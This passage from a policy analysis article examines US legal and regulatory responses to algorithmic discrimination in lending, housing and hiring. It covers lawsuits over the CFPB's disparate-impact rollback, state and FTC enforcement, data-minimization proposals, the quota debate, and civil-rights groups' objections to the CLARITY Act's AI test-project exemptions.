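Opponents have filed at least two lawsuits against the CFPB's rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in Washington in May. On 29 October, the National Urban League and a group of Massachusetts community developers sued in federal district court in Boston, according to NCLC's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). The Washington suit does not ask for temporary relief, so lenders can use the new rule while they wait for a decision.

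States have taken on some of the enforcement. Fourteen attorneys general said in September that they would keep enforcing federal and state civil-rights protections, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA, 2026). Even before the CFPB's rule, Massachusetts had reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender, over allegations that its AI was more likely to deny loans to Black and Hispanic applicants or to give them worse terms. The state also accused Earnest of failing to test its models for disparate impact, and its legal action led the company to agree to start.

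### Private lawsuits and public enforcers

The Leadership Conference and its co-signers ask Congress for enforcement by the FTC and state attorneys general, and for a private right of action, which would let harmed people sue without waiting for the government. Their letter does not specify damages or who should pay legal fees, although those details largely determine whether anyone can use the right.

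In the lending example, suppose each rejected borrower finds another loan that costs $600 more in the first year. No lawyer would hire a statistician for a $600 claim. Together, the 140 additional Black applicants whom the alternative model would have approved lost $84,000 that year, which still might not pay for the expert. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act partly solves this problem by making losing lenders pay the winner's legal fees and allowing punitive damages of up to $500,000 in a class action. A new AI law would need similar provisions. It would also have to deal with arbitration clauses, which companies often use to prevent class actions. The letter does not mention these clauses.

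Attorneys general don't need a client with a large loss, and they can demand records before they sue. But they have small budgets and many other duties, and their priorities change with elections.

The FTC is the least dependable of the three. It now says its general power over unfair business practices does not cover discrimination. That casts doubt on part of a complaint the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) made in 2024 against Aon, a consulting company whose personality tests allegedly screen out autistic applicants. The FTC could still act on the ACLU's other allegation, that Aon deceived customers by advertising its products as "bias free". Congress could give the agency explicit authority over biased software but could not make the commissioners use it. American Banker reports that the Supreme Court ruled in June that a president may remove commissioners over policy differences.

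Only federal and state attorneys general could seek civil penalties under the FRONTIER Act, and such penalties normally go to the government rather than to victims. The U.S. House text would let state attorneys general opt in to receive companies' reports and referrals. Public enforcement suits many of the bill's duties, because a developer that files a safety report late has usually not hurt anyone who could sue. It would work poorly for biased lending, which has identifiable victims with losses to recover.

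### Limits on collecting and keeping data

The July letter also calls for rules on data minimization (collecting only the data a company needs for a particular purpose) and retention (deleting the data after a set time). The letter doesn't propose a time limit or define what a company needs. It cites a Consumer Reports survey in which 78% of people across party lines supported a law on how companies collect, store, share and use personal data.

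Data-minimization rules could prevent some harm without requiring anyone to prove discrimination. An online lender probably doesn't need an applicant's phone contacts or shopping history. If it never collected them, it would have fewer possible proxies for race and less data that a breach could expose. But college scores help slightly to predict repayment, so a lender could argue that it needs them. Minimization would therefore not replace disparate-impact claims.

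Strict privacy rules can also obstruct civil-rights enforcement. An auditor may need to know applicants' races, and a plaintiff suing a lender needs the records of people it rejected. Regulation B generally requires lenders to keep consumer loan applications for 25 months, and the CFPB left the regulation's record-keeping requirements in place. Congress would need to let companies keep data for audits and lawsuits, separate from the data their models use.

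Deleting personal data doesn't delete a model already trained on it. In 2021, the FTC addressed this problem by making Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete the facial-recognition algorithms it had developed from users' photos without proper consent. A private plaintiff might have more difficulty, because the Supreme Court ruled in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) that people can't sue for damages in federal court over a violation that caused them no concrete harm. Someone whose bank kept her data for three years too long but never misused it might have to rely on a regulator or a state court.

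### Whether disparate impact leads to quotas

The administration's main objection is that companies will adjust their results by race to avoid being sued. In its statement, the FTC argues that almost any policy affects some groups more than others, so a company can't protect itself just by being careful. The FTC also considers the business-necessity defense unreliable, so it concludes that only proportional outcomes would dependably protect a company. It further argues that because the government may not discriminate by race, it may not pressure companies into doing so. Justice Antonin Scalia suggested this in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), and a Justice Department opinion of 9 June 2026 applied similar reasoning to Title VII.

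Bains replies that a difference in outcomes is never enough to establish liability. The plaintiff must show a significant gap, a company can defend a practice it needs, and Title VII expressly says that it does not require quotas. In 2015, when the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that limits of this kind avoid serious constitutional problems. Bains also cites a May 2025 legal analysis that found no court had held the doctrine unconstitutional.

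The lending example shows why the dispute is hard to settle. Dropping the college scores moves 140 loans from white applicants to Black ones, which critics could call racial balancing. Bains would say the lender removed an input that did almost nothing except exclude people. His description fits better, because the new model treats every applicant by the same criteria and still leaves a 6.6-point gap. The lender could have kept the scores if removing them had doubled defaults.

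*Ricci* also supports a distinction between designing a test and changing its results. New Haven threw out a firefighters' promotion exam because no Black candidate had scored high enough for promotion, and the Court ruled for the firefighters who had passed. But the majority said an employer may consider how to design a test to be fair to people of every race before giving it. A lender that compares models before launch is in a better position than one that changes applicants' scores afterwards. The Court has since become more hostile to any use of race, so companies can't be certain it would still accept this distinction.

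The FTC also objects to estimating applicants' race from their surnames and addresses. But lenders generally can't ask about race except on mortgages, so rejecting estimates without allowing another source of data makes disparities in car and personal loans almost impossible to measure.

### Cost, responsibility and the burden of proof

Bains admits that proving a workable alternative in a disparate-impact case can be complicated and costly for plaintiffs. Companies complain about the cost of checking everything they do in case somebody sues. When the Mortgage Bankers Association challenged a New Jersey disparate-impact rule on 3 September, it said lenders would have to review their underwriting, pricing and servicing, and perhaps keep a separate set of rules for one state (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

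Bains's reply about quotas is also harder to apply to New Jersey's rule. According to the association, a plaintiff could rely on national or census figures instead of data on a lender's own applicants, and would not have to show that the gap was large or statistically meaningful. In housing and home lending, the company would also have to prove that no less discriminatory method existed. If the association has described the rule correctly, the rule lacks some of the limits that Bains uses to defend the federal doctrine. No judge had ruled on the challenge when Romero reported it.

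The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights uses its poll to argue that the public wants companies to carry the burden of proof. In the poll, which its technology center conducted with Voss Research and Strategy, 75% of respondents wanted companies to prove non-discrimination when they use AI to help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. The figure was 81% among people who thought AI would help them, according to the statement the group and its allies issued in August.

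The July letter and the August statement paraphrase the survey question without giving its exact wording, the sample size or the dates. A random sample of 1,000 people would have a margin of error of only about three points, so the wording matters more than the sample size. Few people will defend a company's right to discriminate, and support might fall if the question mentioned higher loan costs or more lawsuits. A sponsor with a position to promote also chooses which questions to ask. The result is still informative because the requirement in the question is stricter than federal law, which requires the plaintiff to establish a significant disparity before the company must justify anything.

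Companies also complain that they can't tell who is responsible when one business builds a system and another uses it. Courts have given only partial answers. In Mobley's case, the judge ruled that a software vendor can be liable as an employer's agent. Another judge rejected SafeRent's similar defense that it only supplied scores and landlords made the decisions. SafeRent's score had counted against Mary Louis, a Black renter with 16 years of on-time payments, because it didn't account for the housing voucher that would have covered most of her rent. But when Bains wrote in January, an appeals court was still considering whether the Fair Housing Act applied to CoreLogic, whose screening tool had sent landlords "decline" decisions based on criminal records.

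The July letter asks for both developers and deployers to be held liable. An applicant could then sue both without first finding out whose choice caused the bias, and the companies could divide the cost by contract. This would work well for a vendor that sells a screening tool, but it is less convincing for the developer of a general-purpose model, who may not know that anyone is using the model to choose tenants. Congress could reasonably hold that developer liable only if it promoted that use or withheld information the deployer needed to test for bias.

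### The CLARITY Act's AI test projects

The Digital Asset Market Clarity (CLARITY) Act, a bill mainly about cryptocurrency, could also affect liability. Section 10509 would let financial firms run AI test projects exempt from some of the laws that normally apply to them. A firm would propose an alternative way to comply, and an agency would decide whether to accept it.

In September, the Leadership Conference, the National Fair Housing Alliance and seven other groups told Senate leaders that they could not support the section. They described several experiments that they believe an agency could approve:

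- A mortgage company stops collecting data on applicants' race and ethnicity.
- A lender gets protection from enforcement even if evidence shows that it unlawfully rejected Black applicants whose creditworthiness was similar to that of white ones.
- A firm offers only expensive products in areas with many Black and Latino applicants and keeps its better products for white areas.
- A lender ignores a homeowner who complains that an appraisal was racially biased.

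AI Now, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) joined a separate letter before a procedural vote scheduled for 15 September. CDT's *Coalition Urges Senate Not to Let Companies Waive Financial Regulations for AI* (2026) says the exemptions would increase risks to consumers' privacy, financial security and access to financial opportunities.

There is a reasonable case for supervised experiments, since a rule written for human appraisers may block a more accurate computer valuation, and a small trial could show whether the rule is still useful. But a trial is only worth running if it records who is harmed, and the first of the groups' examples would remove the data needed to do that. The bill would also forbid the reports to Congress from naming the participating firms, so outsiders could not easily connect customers' complaints to an experiment.

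The examples are the signers' interpretation of the section, and an agency could refuse all of them. But the CFPB has already abandoned disparate impact in lending, so it can ignore unintentional bias without a waiver. The groups have more to fear from waivers that cover intentional discrimination, which the FTC says it will still prosecute, or that stop the data collection that private plaintiffs and state attorneys general depend on.
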